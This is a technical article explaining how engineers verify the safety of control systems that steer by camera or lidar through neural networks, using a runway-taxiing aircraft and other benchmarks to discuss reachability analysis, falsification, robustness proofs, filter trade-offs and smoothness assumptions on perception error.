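# Assuring control systems that act on images and point clouds: smoothness, nearness to data, generative sensor models and known environments

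## The control loop with a camera or lidar in it, and what a safety guarantee says

A control system measures what a machine is doing, computes a command from the measurement, applies the command and measures again. In a thermostat or a simple autopilot, the measurement is a few numbers, such as a temperature or an altitude. Many newer machines instead carry a camera, or a lidar, which sends out laser beams and measures the distance to the surface each beam hits. A neural network (a function with many coefficients that engineers fit to example data) then turns the image or scan into something the controller can use. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. The hardware industry uses it widely. Machines that steer by camera or lidar are harder to verify, because any proof about them has to assume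 something about what the sensor will deliver.

### One loop, step by step

Much of the research uses the same test case, in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a small propeller aircraft, taxis down a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft steers using a camera on its right wing. Boeing built an experimental system called TaxiNet for this task, and researchers at Stanford trained a deliberately small network for it.

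The state x is the short list of numbers that describe the controlled system, here d and θ. The distance from the centreline, d, is measured in metres and is positive on one side and negative on the other. The heading error, θ, is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction of the runway, and is positive when the nose points towards the positive side. The environmental conditions, ξ, include everything else that affects the image, such as the time of day, clouds and tyre marks. They also include how far the aircraft has rolled down the runway, because that determines whether the camera faces a dash of the centreline or a gap.

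State and conditions together determine the observation y, meaning what the sensor delivers at one moment, through the sensor map q:

y = q(x, ξ)

In the taxi example, the camera image has 200 × 360 colour pixels. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) crop the image, shrink it to 8 × 16 grey pixels and shift the brightness so that the average is always 0.5. We count this processing as part of q, so y is a list of 128 numbers. For a lidar, y would be a list of measured distances or the corresponding cloud of points in space, and the rest of the loop would stay the same.

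Next comes the perception map p, a neural network that takes y and returns an estimate of part of the state. Sometimes the part is the whole, as with d and θ here. In an emergency-braking benchmark that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the state is the distance to an obstacle and the speed of the car, and the network estimates only the distance. A matrix C covers both cases by picking out the part that the network estimates. The perception error is then

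e = p(y) − Cx

The controller π turns the estimates into an action u, here a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the law

u = −0.74 d̂ − 0.44 θ̂

where the hats mark estimates. The coefficients fit distances in metres and angles in degrees: ten metres off the line, with the nose straight, the wheel turns 7.4° back towards it. (In radians, 7.4 would be more than a full turn.)

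Last, the dynamics f give the next state from the present state and the action. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and has 5 m between its front and back wheels, so for a time step of Δt seconds the model is

d ← d + 5 Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + Δt tan u (the added term in radians)

Put together, one turn of the closed loop reads

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(p(q(xₜ, ξₜ))))

In this loop, each action changes the next observation. A wrong estimate shifts the aircraft, so the camera takes its next image from a place the aircraft would not otherwise have visited.

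Julian and colleagues merge two of these pieces. Their steering law is linear in the estimates, and so is the last layer of their network, so multiplying the two sets of coefficients gives a single network that maps 128 pixels to a rudder command with exactly the same behaviour. An end-to-end network in the usual sense is trained from the start to map observations to actions, and none of its layers need contain an estimate of d or θ. In that case u = π(y), and there is no p and no e. A proof that begins with a bound on the perception error cannot be used, and the analysis must treat the sensor and the whole network together.

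### The safety property

The requirement is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges lie 10 m from the centreline. Written out:

for every starting state x₀ in X₀, every sequence of conditions ξ₀, ξ₁, … and every time t, |dₜ| ≤ 10

The set of permitted starting states, X₀, cannot be the whole runway. An aircraft at d = 9.9 m with its nose 10° outward drifts towards the edge at 0.87 m/s and crosses it long before the steering law can turn it back. The guarantee must also state whether "every time t" has an upper limit. The benchmark version in Akinwande and colleagues covers 16 seconds, as 320 steps of 0.05 s. A proof without a time limit needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop cannot leave once it is inside.

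Ten metres is also a lenient standard. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*).

### Proving it when the controller receives the true state

Suppose there is no camera and the controller receives d and θ directly. Verification tools for this case are mature enough to be compared every year. In the comparison described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools worked on 12 benchmarks in which a neural network receives the state of the plant. The network for a cruise controller, for example, has five inputs and five layers of 20 neurons.

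The central object is the reachable set, which contains every state that the closed loop can reach from X₀. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, point out that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation contains no state with |d| > 10, no run leaves the runway. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because that state may be unreachable.

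As an example of one step with intervals, suppose d can be anywhere in [2, 3] and θ anywhere in [−2°, 2°], with Δt = 1 s to keep the numbers readable.

1. Bound the action. The law gives its lowest value at d = 3, θ = 2° and its highest at d = 2, θ = −2°, so u lies in [−3.10°, −0.60°].
2. Bound the next distance. Since 5 sin 2° is 0.17, the new d lies in [2 − 0.17, 3 + 0.17] = [1.83, 3.17].
3. Bound the next heading. At these small angles tan u is almost u itself, so the new θ lies in [−2° − 3.10°, 2° − 0.60°] = [−5.10°, 1.40°].

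The new box is far from the runway's edge, so this step passes, and the new box becomes the input to the next one.

The box is also too big. Its lowest heading, −5.10°, combines a start at θ = −2° with a steering angle of −3.10°, but the law produces −3.10° only when θ is +2°. The headings that can occur lie between −3.34° and −0.36°. After a second step, the interval for θ grows to [−8.07°, 2.29°], while the true headings shrink to between about −3.96° and −1.81°. The aircraft is settling onto a course back to the centreline, but the boxes are spreading out and, given enough steps, can reach the edge of the runway even though no aircraft does.

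Smaller boxes help, because less correlation gets lost inside each of them. Katz and colleagues cut the state space into 128 × 128 cells, bound the action over each cell, and list the cells that the resulting box overlaps one step later. (A learned image generator stands in for the camera in their loop, but the bookkeeping is the same.) Each cell then receives a mark F, which is 1 for cells beyond the runway's edge and otherwise follows the rule

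F(cell) = the largest F among its possible next cells

A cell with F = 0 is proven to be a safe start, and one with F = 1 is undecided. Other methods work backward from the unsafe set. They over-approximate the states from which the loop could reach it, then check that X₀ contains none of them.

Replacing the linear law with a neural network changes only item 1, but makes it the hard part. These networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A toy network shows how tools bound the output. Its input a lies in [−1, 1] and its output is ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), which equals |a|, so the true range is [0, 1].

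Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each term and [0, 2] for the sum, which is sound but twice as wide as it needs to be. Linear bounds are tighter. Over this range ReLU(a) is at most (a + 1)/2 and ReLU(−a) is at most (1 − a)/2, and adding the two cancels a and gives the exact upper limit of 1. Splitting the input at zero also works, because one of the terms vanishes on each half. Alternating splitting with bounding is called branch and bound. A mixed-integer encoding represents the network exactly by adding a binary variable for each neuron whose input may have either sign. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues recall, so nobody expects a method that stays fast on every large network.

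### Testing, falsification and verification

Testing means running the loop and recording what happens. Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations of their taxiing network under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than 1.02 m.

Falsification tries to disprove that a system meets its requirement by searching for a run that breaks it. The same team had an algorithm choose disturbances to the images, with a cap on how much any pixel could change on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cap of 0.028, the search found a sequence of 26 disturbed images, one per second, that took the aircraft 10 m off the centreline. At 0.027 it found none, but one may still exist, because passing runs can't prove that the requirement always holds. When failures are rare, even statistical confidence takes a great deal of testing. *Abstractions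 for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive some 8.8 billion miles to show that it matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Testing and falsification differ more in purpose than in method. Fremont and colleagues looked for failures in Boeing's TaxiNet, and random sampling was enough to find them. They varied the starting position and heading, time of day, clouds and rain, and required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. Of more than 4,000 runs, 55.2% met the requirement and 9.1% left the runway. Retraining on a wider range of images, sampled to spread the examples evenly, cut the departures to 0.6%.

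As a check, they repeated the failing runs with the true d and θ in place of the network's estimates, and every run met the requirement. So the controller and the dynamics were sound in those cases, and the failures came from perception. Even a flawless state-based proof like the one above would have missed them all.

Verification is the proof that no failing run exists, within the model. Its result is a worst-case guarantee when it covers every condition ξ in some set, however unlikely. A probabilistic guarantee instead limits the chance of failure, and it needs a probability distribution over starts and conditions before that chance means anything. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for sampling-based verification, supplies an example from the same runway. The aircraft starts 5 m off the centreline with a heading error of 10°, random noise corrupts each pixel, and the question is whether the aircraft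 is within 1 m of the line after 100 m. The number of simulated runs N comes from a standard inequality of statistics:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001 this gives 381 runs. With probability at least 0.999, the share of successes in those runs is then within 0.1 of the true probability. This takes little computation, and the bound holds for a network of any size. But even if all 381 runs succeeded, the bound would still allow a failure rate of one in ten, and shrinking ε to 0.001 would take about 3.8 million runs. The estimate also applies only to that start and that kind of noise, so it doesn't cover a change such as a shadow across the runway.

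### If A holds, the system is safe

Every guarantee of either kind depends on a condition. For the worst case, Hsieh reasons that the real system is safe if it is proved safe in a model of its environment and the model allows everything the real environment can do. If the model leaves something out, the proof is still valid for the model but doesn't show that the real aircraft is safe. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) has a table column showing how each method it surveys models the environment, the sensor and the network, which is in effect a list of such conditions.

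In the state-based proof, A has two parts: the dynamics f are right, and the controller receives the true state. A camera or lidar makes the second part false, and something weaker has to take its place. Some methods bound the perception error from samples, with perception contracts or conformal prediction. Other proofs rest on one or more of four assumptions:

- Smoothness: the perception error changes only at a limited rate as the state moves away from a state where engineers have measured it.
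- Nearness to data: the closed loop stays within a region around the training data, the trusted domain, where a bound on the perception error holds.
- A generative sensor model: a trained network g(x, z), whose extra inputs z (the latents) stand for the differences between observations at the same state, can produce every observation that the real sensor could deliver.
- A known environment: the geometry and appearance of the surroundings are given, so that a computer can work out what the sensor delivers at each state.

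## Why images and point clouds make the loop hard to verify

The state-based proof started from a box of states and pushed it through the steering law. With a camera in the loop, the same step pushes a set of images through a neural network. This requires a description of the set and enough computing power to push it through the network.

### No formula for the images at a state

Let Y(x) be the set of observations q(x, ξ) that the sensor can deliver at state x as the conditions ξ vary. A proof needs Y(x) or a larger set that contains it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of the set of all images with a car 5 metres ahead. Membership depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and no equation determines which images belong. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying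 Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, remark that a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, although the safety requirement "stay in the lane" is a one-line condition on the car's position.

The obvious substitute for Y(x) is a box that gives each pixel its own range. In the taxi example, the 128 pixels always average 0.5, so every frame lies on a flat slice of the box with zero volume. Even on that slice, nearly every point looks like static, because the box lets each pixel vary independently, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) make the same point about colour arrays of 256 × 256 pixels in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. A proof over the box has to cover all the static, where training never constrained the network's output, so the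 bounds are likely to be too wide to prove anything.

Lidar has the same problem. When the sensor faces a flat wall, the wall's distance and angle determine hundreds of readings, but a box lets each reading vary independently. Reflections make this worse, because a beam that bounces off a shiny surface can return a distance unrelated to the nearest obstacle. In one method that Mitra and colleagues survey, engineers train a classifier just to predict which beams will go wrong this way. Generative sensor models are one way to supply the missing specification.

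### Size

The cruise controller in the state-based comparison has five inputs. A 32 × 32 colour frame in the emergency-braking benchmark has 3,072 numbers. LaneNet, the lane detector that Hsieh and colleagues study, takes 512 × 256 colour images, each with 393,216 numbers, and contains two 18-layer sub-networks.

When every input dimension is split, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 128 × 128 grid over the taxi states has 16,384 cells, which a computer can work through. Halving the range of values of each of 128 pixels just once gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells.

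*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that depth also makes verification harder, because each layer adds its own over-approximation. Akinwande and colleagues measured this effect on the braking benchmark, using a small image generator in place of the camera. In about 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells of the state space with a perception network of 98,000 coefficients, but only 10 cells with one of 1.73 million. The larger network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m. Even the grey version of the benchmark, with two state variables and 32 × 32 frames, took 1,043 GPU-hours.

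### What a pixel-robustness proof covers

Verifiers do attempt much larger networks when the question is narrower. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark built on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million coefficients and 150,528 inputs. A typical problem in such a competition fixes one image y₀ and one number ε and asks for a proof that

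for every y with |yᵢ − y₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the network assigns y the same class as y₀

In a benchmark with two small vision transformers, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. For a perception map, the corresponding claim is that p(y) stays within some δ of p(y₀).

Such a proof covers only a tiny box around one recorded image. In one second the taxiing aircraft rolls 5 m, and a painted dash moves through the frame. A pixel that showed asphalt now shows white paint, a change far larger than 1/255, so the new frame lies outside the box. Covering a whole run would take boxes around every frame the camera might record, but the specification that would list those frames is missing.

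The proof also shows only that the output stays constant, not that it is correct. A perception map that always returned d̂ = 0 would pass for every ε, but a controller using it would never steer an aircraft back to the centreline. The two transformers classify only about 60% of clean test images correctly, and a proof around one image doesn't cover the others. According to Mitra and colleagues, the tools can't check accuracy instead because the true state is not an input to the network, so whether the estimate matches it is not a property of the network alone.

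An engineer learns little from a failed proof either. Many images have a nearby array that the network gets wrong, so proofs of robustness often fail, yet Hsieh and colleagues point out that a closed loop may tolerate an occasional wrong estimate. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is on the centreline and pointing along it, and the distance estimated from one frame is wrong by 5 m. If the steering updates once per second and later estimates are correct, the aircraft strays about 0.6 m and then returns.

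### Errors that feed themselves

The loop can also turn a rare error into a permanent one. Suppose a perception map is exact everywhere except between 7.9 and 8.1 m from the centreline, where it returns d̂ = 0. On test images spread evenly across the 20 m runway, 1% fall in that band, and the average error is 0.08 m. If the aircraft is rolling parallel to the centreline at d = 8 m, the estimate is zero, so the steering angle is zero and the aircraft stays at 8 m. Every frame of that run then falls in the bad 1%. The test average is correct for the test images, but it doesn't predict the error on this run because the steering affects which images the camera records.

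Safety depends on where prediction errors occur as well as how often. Chakraborty and Bansal note that an error that may have no effect on a fast drone in an empty hallway may make the same drone crash near a wall.

Feedback also amplifies the over-approximation in the analysis. Cai and colleagues divided the states of the braking benchmark into cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A car 60 m from the obstacle and moving at under 0.3 m/s advances at most 1.5 cm in a 0.05 s step. But its reachable set then touches the neighbouring cell, so the analysis marks that whole cell as reachable and starts the next step from there, which adds the same error again. After about five seconds of simulated time, the over-approximated set includes a collision. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove any state safe.

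### Searching the closed loop for failures

Chakraborty and Bansal avoid searching among images. They fix the conditions ξ, for example one runway at one time of day, so that the action depends on the state alone:

u = π(p(q(x, ξ)))

No formula gives this function, but a photorealistic simulator can render the image at any x, and the network and controller then compute u from it. Their method does this once for each point of a grid over the state space.

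Next it works backward from the unsafe set. Let l(x) be the distance from x to that set, negative inside it, and let V(x, t) be the smallest value that l takes along the run that starts from x at time t and ends at the horizon T. A run fails if V(x, t) ≤ 0. At the horizon V(x, T) = l(x), and for a short time step Δt

V(x, t) = min { l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) }

where x′ is the state that the loop reaches from x after Δt. As Δt shrinks, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation that standard software solves on a grid. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the set of starts that end in failure.

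For the taxi problem, they added the position along the runway as a third state variable and used 101 points per variable, which required about a million images. The computation took 6.5 hours, and they estimate that simulating a run from each point would have taken more than two months. They also computed the tube for a loop with perfect perception, so that any extra failures in the image-based loop could only come from the camera and network.

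The extra failures clustered near the runway's edges, where an aircraft with its nose turned outward sees little of the runway. More of them occurred to the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and has a poorer view from that side. Near the 110 m mark, the network responded to a stripe at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline, and the aircraft followed the stripe off the runway. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce this failure once. When the researchers covered the stripe with a patch of runway colour, a run from the same start succeeded, as did one at night, when the stripe was too dark to see. Darkness caused a failure from another start, near the left edge, where the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because the centreline was too dim.

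The other system was a wheeled robot moving through scanned office buildings. It had five state variables and a network that turned a 224 × 224 colour image, the robot's speeds and a goal into the next waypoint. The grid had about 24 million points, and the analysis took 6.5 days. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs, tried to fit through gaps too narrow for its body, and drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible. It also hit one particular wall, but the error disappeared when that wall was given the colour of a different wall.

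Like any falsification method, this one can miss failures. The taxi grid has a point every 0.22 m across the runway and every 1.5 m along it, and the method interpolates in between, so it can miss a sharp jump in the sensor map between two points. Each tube holds for only one setting of ξ. The number of grid points multiplies with every added state variable, which limits the method to systems with few state variables.

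### States that look alike

Some errors don't come from the network at all. Suppose two states x₁ and x₂ can produce the same observation y. The perception map returns one estimate for both, so the two errors differ by exactly Cx₁ − Cx₂, and at least one of them has size

|e| ≥ |Cx₁ − Cx₂| / 2

In a long corridor with bare walls, a lidar scan is the same at two points 10 m apart. Any perception map that estimates position along the corridor from one scan must therefore be wrong by at least 5 m at one of those points, however much data it was trained on. Cameras have a milder version of this problem everywhere because an image has finitely many pixels. Mitra and colleagues describe an analysis that divides space into regions within which a modelled camera records the same image.

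A single sharp frame shows where things are but not how fast they move, so the braking controller in the benchmark receives the car's true speed separately. Without a speed sensor, the system has to combine frames over time, but many of the methods in the survey by Mitra and colleagues treat perception as a map from one frame to one estimate. The machine could also move to get a better view, but *VISION-SLS* (2026) points out that classical designs, which separate estimation from control, rule this out.

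### A trade-off in combining frames

The usual tool for combining frames is a filter, which predicts the next state from the dynamics and then corrects the prediction with the latest measurement. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that tuning a filter for accuracy makes it more sensitive to changes in the perception error. Their model is

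xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + wₜ

p(yₜ) = C xₜ + eₜ

where w and e are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariances Q and R. (The proof leaves out the control input.) The filter is

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + K [p(yₜ₊₁) − C A x̂ₜ]

with a constant gain K that sets how strongly a new measurement corrects the prediction. Engineers estimate R from training data, and in the rain the true R may be larger. Let M(K) be the long-run mean squared error of x̂, and D(K) the rate at which M(K) grows with R. The Kalman filter, the standard choice, uses the gain that minimises M(K) for the estimated R.

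With a single state variable and C = 1, the two quantities are

M(K) = [(1 − K)² Q + K² R] / [1 − A²(1 − K)²]

D(K) = K² / [1 − A²(1 − K)²]

Taking A = 0.9 and Q = 1, and an engineer who believes that R = 1, gives these values:

| Gain K | Error M if R = 1 | Sensitivity D | Error M if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Kalman) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 |

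The Kalman gain performs better than a lower gain when the engineer has the right value for R, the measurement noise covariance. If the noise has twice the expected standard deviation, the lower gain performs better. A gain of zero is perfectly robust to errors in R because the filter then ignores the camera.

The general proof minimises D(K) + λM(K) for a weight λ > 0 and shows that each λ has exactly one best gain. Take λ₁ < λ₂ with best gains K₁ and K₂, and write M₁, D₁, M₂ and D₂ for their values. Since each gain is best for its own weight,

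D₁ + λ₁M₁ < D₂ + λ₁M₂

D₂ + λ₂M₂ < D₁ + λ₂M₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives M₂ < M₁, and the upper line then gives D₁ < D₂. So among the best gains, from zero to the Kalman gain, less error always comes with more sensitivity.

The theorem assumes stable dynamics. Al Makdah and colleagues extend it to unstable systems but leave open the borderline case, in which A has eigenvalues of magnitude 1. Their test vehicle is such a case because its position is the running sum of its velocity, so the evidence for it is numerical. In simulation, the Kalman filter tracked a path better than a more cautious filter under the expected noise, but worse when the noise covariance was 25 times larger. The trade-off also appeared with non-Gaussian errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather, and when they optimised the filter and controller together.

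The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The theorem concerns the gain K, with the perception map p held fixed, so it does not imply that a more accurate network must be less robust. A better network lowers R and reduces the error at every gain above zero. The theorem also does not cover a filter that re-estimates R as the weather changes, because the gain of such a filter is not constant. Sensitivity here is an average over random noise, not a worst case. Most importantly for safety, the model assumes that only the spread of the errors changes and that their mean stays at zero. The runway stripe violates this assumption because it pulls the estimate in the same direction frame after frame, which no choice of R can describe.

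## The assumption that perception error changes smoothly with the state

A limit on the size of the perception error covers a steady bias, such as the one from the runway stripe, as well as random noise. Engineers can measure the error wherever they know the true state by recording an image, running the network and subtracting the true value from its output. In operation, the system also passes through states in between, where they haven't measured the error. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) handles these states by assuming that the error changes gradually with the state.

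Hold the conditions ξ fixed, so that the error depends on the state alone:

e(x) = p(q(x)) − Cx

Take a training state x_d and a radius r. The error has slope bound S around x_d if

‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S ‖x − x_d‖ for every x within r of x_d

and Lipschitz constant L in the same region if

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′ within r of x_d

The slope bound compares each state with the single state x_d, whereas the Lipschitz constant compares every pair of states. Every Lipschitz constant is therefore a slope bound, but a slope bound need not be a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the error is zero within 0.5 m of x_d and 0.1 m everywhere else. Then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 is a slope bound, but no Lipschitz constant exists, because two states on either side of the step can be arbitrarily close while their errors differ by 0.1 m.

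The assumption is about how the composed error changes with the state, so the image itself can change sharply. For example, a passing centreline dash changes many pixels but hardly changes a good network's estimate of d. A perception map with no error has S = 0, however much the images change.

Assuming that the sensor map and the perception map are each Lipschitz, with constants L_q and L_p, is a poor substitute for assuming that the error itself is Lipschitz. It only bounds the error's Lipschitz constant by L_p L_q + ‖C‖. If perception is perfect, p(q(x)) = Cx, so L_p L_q is at least ‖C‖ and the bound is at least 2‖C‖, although the true constant is zero.

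### From a training state to its neighbours

Lemma 3.1 of Dean and colleagues takes one line to prove. For any x within r of x_d, write

e(x) = e(x_d) + [e(x) − e(x_d)]

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the slope bound limits the bracket, so

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(x_d)‖ + S ‖x − x_d‖

If the error at the training state is 0.1 m and S = 0.2, the error 0.5 m away is at most 0.2 m. If several training states lie within range, the lowest of their bounds applies.

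Suppose the controller can tolerate perception errors up to γ. The lemma guarantees that the error is at most γ within a ball around each training state x_d, with radius (γ − ‖e(x_d)‖)/S, or r if that is smaller. With γ = 0.3 m, the radius is 1 m. Dean and colleagues call the union of these balls a safe set, but the guarantee covers only perception, and a ball may well contain an obstacle. The union is a trusted domain, and showing that the system stays inside it requires a further argument about the controller.

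The distance between states has to combine unlike quantities, metres and degrees in the taxi example, so the value of S depends on how many degrees count as one metre. The lemma also requires the conditions ξ to be the same in training and in operation. At x = x_d it allows no change in the error, yet images taken from the same spot at noon and at dusk can produce different estimates. Dean and colleagues remark that many of their results extend to noise to which the perception map has a bounded response, such as random pixel noise. Nightfall is harder to treat this way, since in one of Chakraborty and Bansal's cases it alone determined whether the taxiing aircraft stayed on the runway.

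### Estimating the slope from samples

Nobody can derive S, because q is unknown. Dean and colleagues estimate it from a second dataset. Around each training state they sample further states xᵢ, record the error at each one and take the steepest slope they observe:

Ŝ = max over i of ‖e(xᵢ) − e(x_d)‖ / ‖xᵢ − x_d‖

The largest Ŝ over all training states is the estimate for the whole set. It can be too low but not too high, because the steepest slope may fall between samples.

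Their Proposition 3.2 supplies a margin. It assumes that the samples leave no state within r of x_d more than ε from a sample, that the error has Lipschitz constant L there, and that the true steepest slope occurs at some state x* at least τ from x_d. Let x′ be a sample within ε of x*. Then

‖e(x*) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ ‖e(x′) − e(x_d)‖ + ‖e(x*) − e(x′)‖

≤ Ŝ ‖x′ − x_d‖ + Lε

≤ Ŝ (‖x* − x_d‖ + ε) + Lε

Dividing by ‖x* − x_d‖, which is at least τ, gives

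S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ

(The printed proof has a minus sign before the L term in one line. It is a slip and doesn't affect the result.)

With Ŝ = 0.2, L = 0.4, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the ratio ε/τ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.26. In the example above, the trusted distance around the training state shrinks from 1 m to 0.77 m.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, n. A grid that leaves no gap larger than ε needs (r/ε)ⁿ points around each training state. For r = 1 and ε = 0.05, this gives 20² = 400 samples in two dimensions and 20⁶ = 64 million in six. With 200 training states, the totals are 80,000 and 12.8 billion, and each sample is an image with a known true state. Halving ε in six dimensions multiplies the count by 64.

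The formula also contains L and τ, which are as unknown as S. An engineer can choose τ, because the same proof bounds the slope at every state farther than τ from x_d, and can use L for nearer states. L is the bigger problem. Anyone who knew L could set S = L and skip the sampling, so the proposition helps only if it gives a value below L. In the example, this requires ε to be less than a third of τ.

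### Why L is no easier to find

The earlier perception map is exact except between 7.9 and 8.1 m from the centreline, where it returns zero. Samples at 7.85 and 8.15 m both show no error, so a grid with that spacing gives Ŝ = 0, while the error in the band is about 8 m. The proposition remains true, because the step makes L infinite and the bound vacuous, but the step does not show up in the data.

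This is a general limitation. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), unless the data include every point, they support only a lower confidence bound on the constant. This bound converges to the true value as data accumulate, and lowering the confidence level makes it overshoot more often, so it can serve as an estimate, but a safety proof needs more than that.

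With extra assumptions about the function, random sampling does find nearly the right constant eventually. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a worst-case bound on the chance that N uniform samples fail to do so:

3 exp(−κ N δ²ⁿ⁻¹)

Here δ is the tolerance and κ depends on the dimension n. With δ = 0.1, the factor multiplying κN is 10⁻³ in two dimensions and 10⁻¹¹ in six, so the required N is a hundred million times larger in six dimensions, not counting any change in κ. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also shows that the task gets harder as the dimension increases, whatever the function.

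*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) estimates its constants with extreme value theory, which uses the largest values in samples to infer how large a quantity can get. The user picks a probability, and the method returns a value that exceeds the true constant with that probability, but only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The paper's safety theorem assumes that the estimated constants are valid. The paper also considers bounding the error by a single constant over the whole region. This bound needs no slope, but a spike in the error at a few states makes it loose everywhere else.

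The bootstrap, another standard remedy, resamples the data to judge how reliable an estimate is, but Dean and colleagues note that it typically fails for a maximum. *VISION-SLS* uses a polynomial instead of a slope. It fits the polynomial as low as possible while keeping it above the measured errors, with a penalty for each point that still lies above the curve. According to the paper, Lipschitz-type bounds can be rigorous but tend to be overly conservative or to have kinks that hamper the planner. The polynomial is smooth and quick to evaluate, but the paper says it is most reliable near the calibration data. Between the data points, nothing forces the true error to stay below it.

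### Corners, occlusion and failed matches

Perception error can change steeply with the state, but sensors can also produce true jumps. If a robot is 2 m from a wall and one lidar ray just catches the wall's end, moving the robot a millimetre sideways can make the ray miss that wall and hit another 10 m away. That reading then jumps by 8 m, so the sensor map has no Lipschitz constant.

Whether the jump reaches the perception error depends on p. Let y⁻ and y⁺ be the observations just before and just after. The true value Cx changes continuously, so the jump in the error is

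p(y⁺) − p(y⁻)

and it vanishes exactly when the perception map gives the same estimate for both. Making p continuous isn't enough, because y⁻ and y⁺ are far apart and a continuous function may take quite different values at them. Accuracy does help. If the error is at most δ on both sides, the jump is at most 2δ.

Suppose p returns the shortest reading in the scan as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the rays are 1° apart. If the wall faces the robot squarely, the next ray still hits it and reads 2/cos 1° = 2.0003 m, so the 8 m jump shrinks to 0.3 mm. If the obstacle is instead a pole 3 cm wide, it can fall between two rays, which are 3.5 cm apart at 2 m. The estimate then jumps to 10 m while the pole is still 2 m away, and the scan is the same as one taken with no pole there. A perception map could still estimate the distance correctly, but only if the other rays determined the robot's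 position and it had learned in training where the pole stands.

Much the same happens when an object comes out of occlusion. A pedestrian stands behind a parked van, 12 m from the car, and the next visible obstacle is 30 m away. A network that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle is wrong by 18 m until the pedestrian comes into view, and a moment later it may be right. Keeping earlier frames in memory doesn't help, since none of them shows the pedestrian. But the same event need not affect a network that estimates the car's position in its lane.

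Feature matching is different because the perception map itself creates the jump. Visual odometry estimates a camera's position by matching distinctive points in the new image to the same points in stored images from known positions. Even if the image changes only slightly, a wrong match can make the estimated position jump. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, tested such a method at 2,500 grid points, using images from the driving simulator CARLA. It was very accurate at many points, but failed matches caused large errors at others scattered among them. Two methods that compare whole images pixel by pixel had smoother errors. A fourth method adds new images to its map as the camera moves, and its large errors occurred where a building, a wall or a statue blocked the view.

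Dean and colleagues acknowledge that visual odometry may violate their smoothness assumption when matching fails. The system stayed safe in their simulations, so they infer that no such failure occurred under their controller. They also plotted test errors against the distance to the nearest training state, and the errors for all three of their perception maps followed the pattern that a local slope bound predicts. This evidence covers only the sampled states, and sampling can easily miss a rare matching failure.

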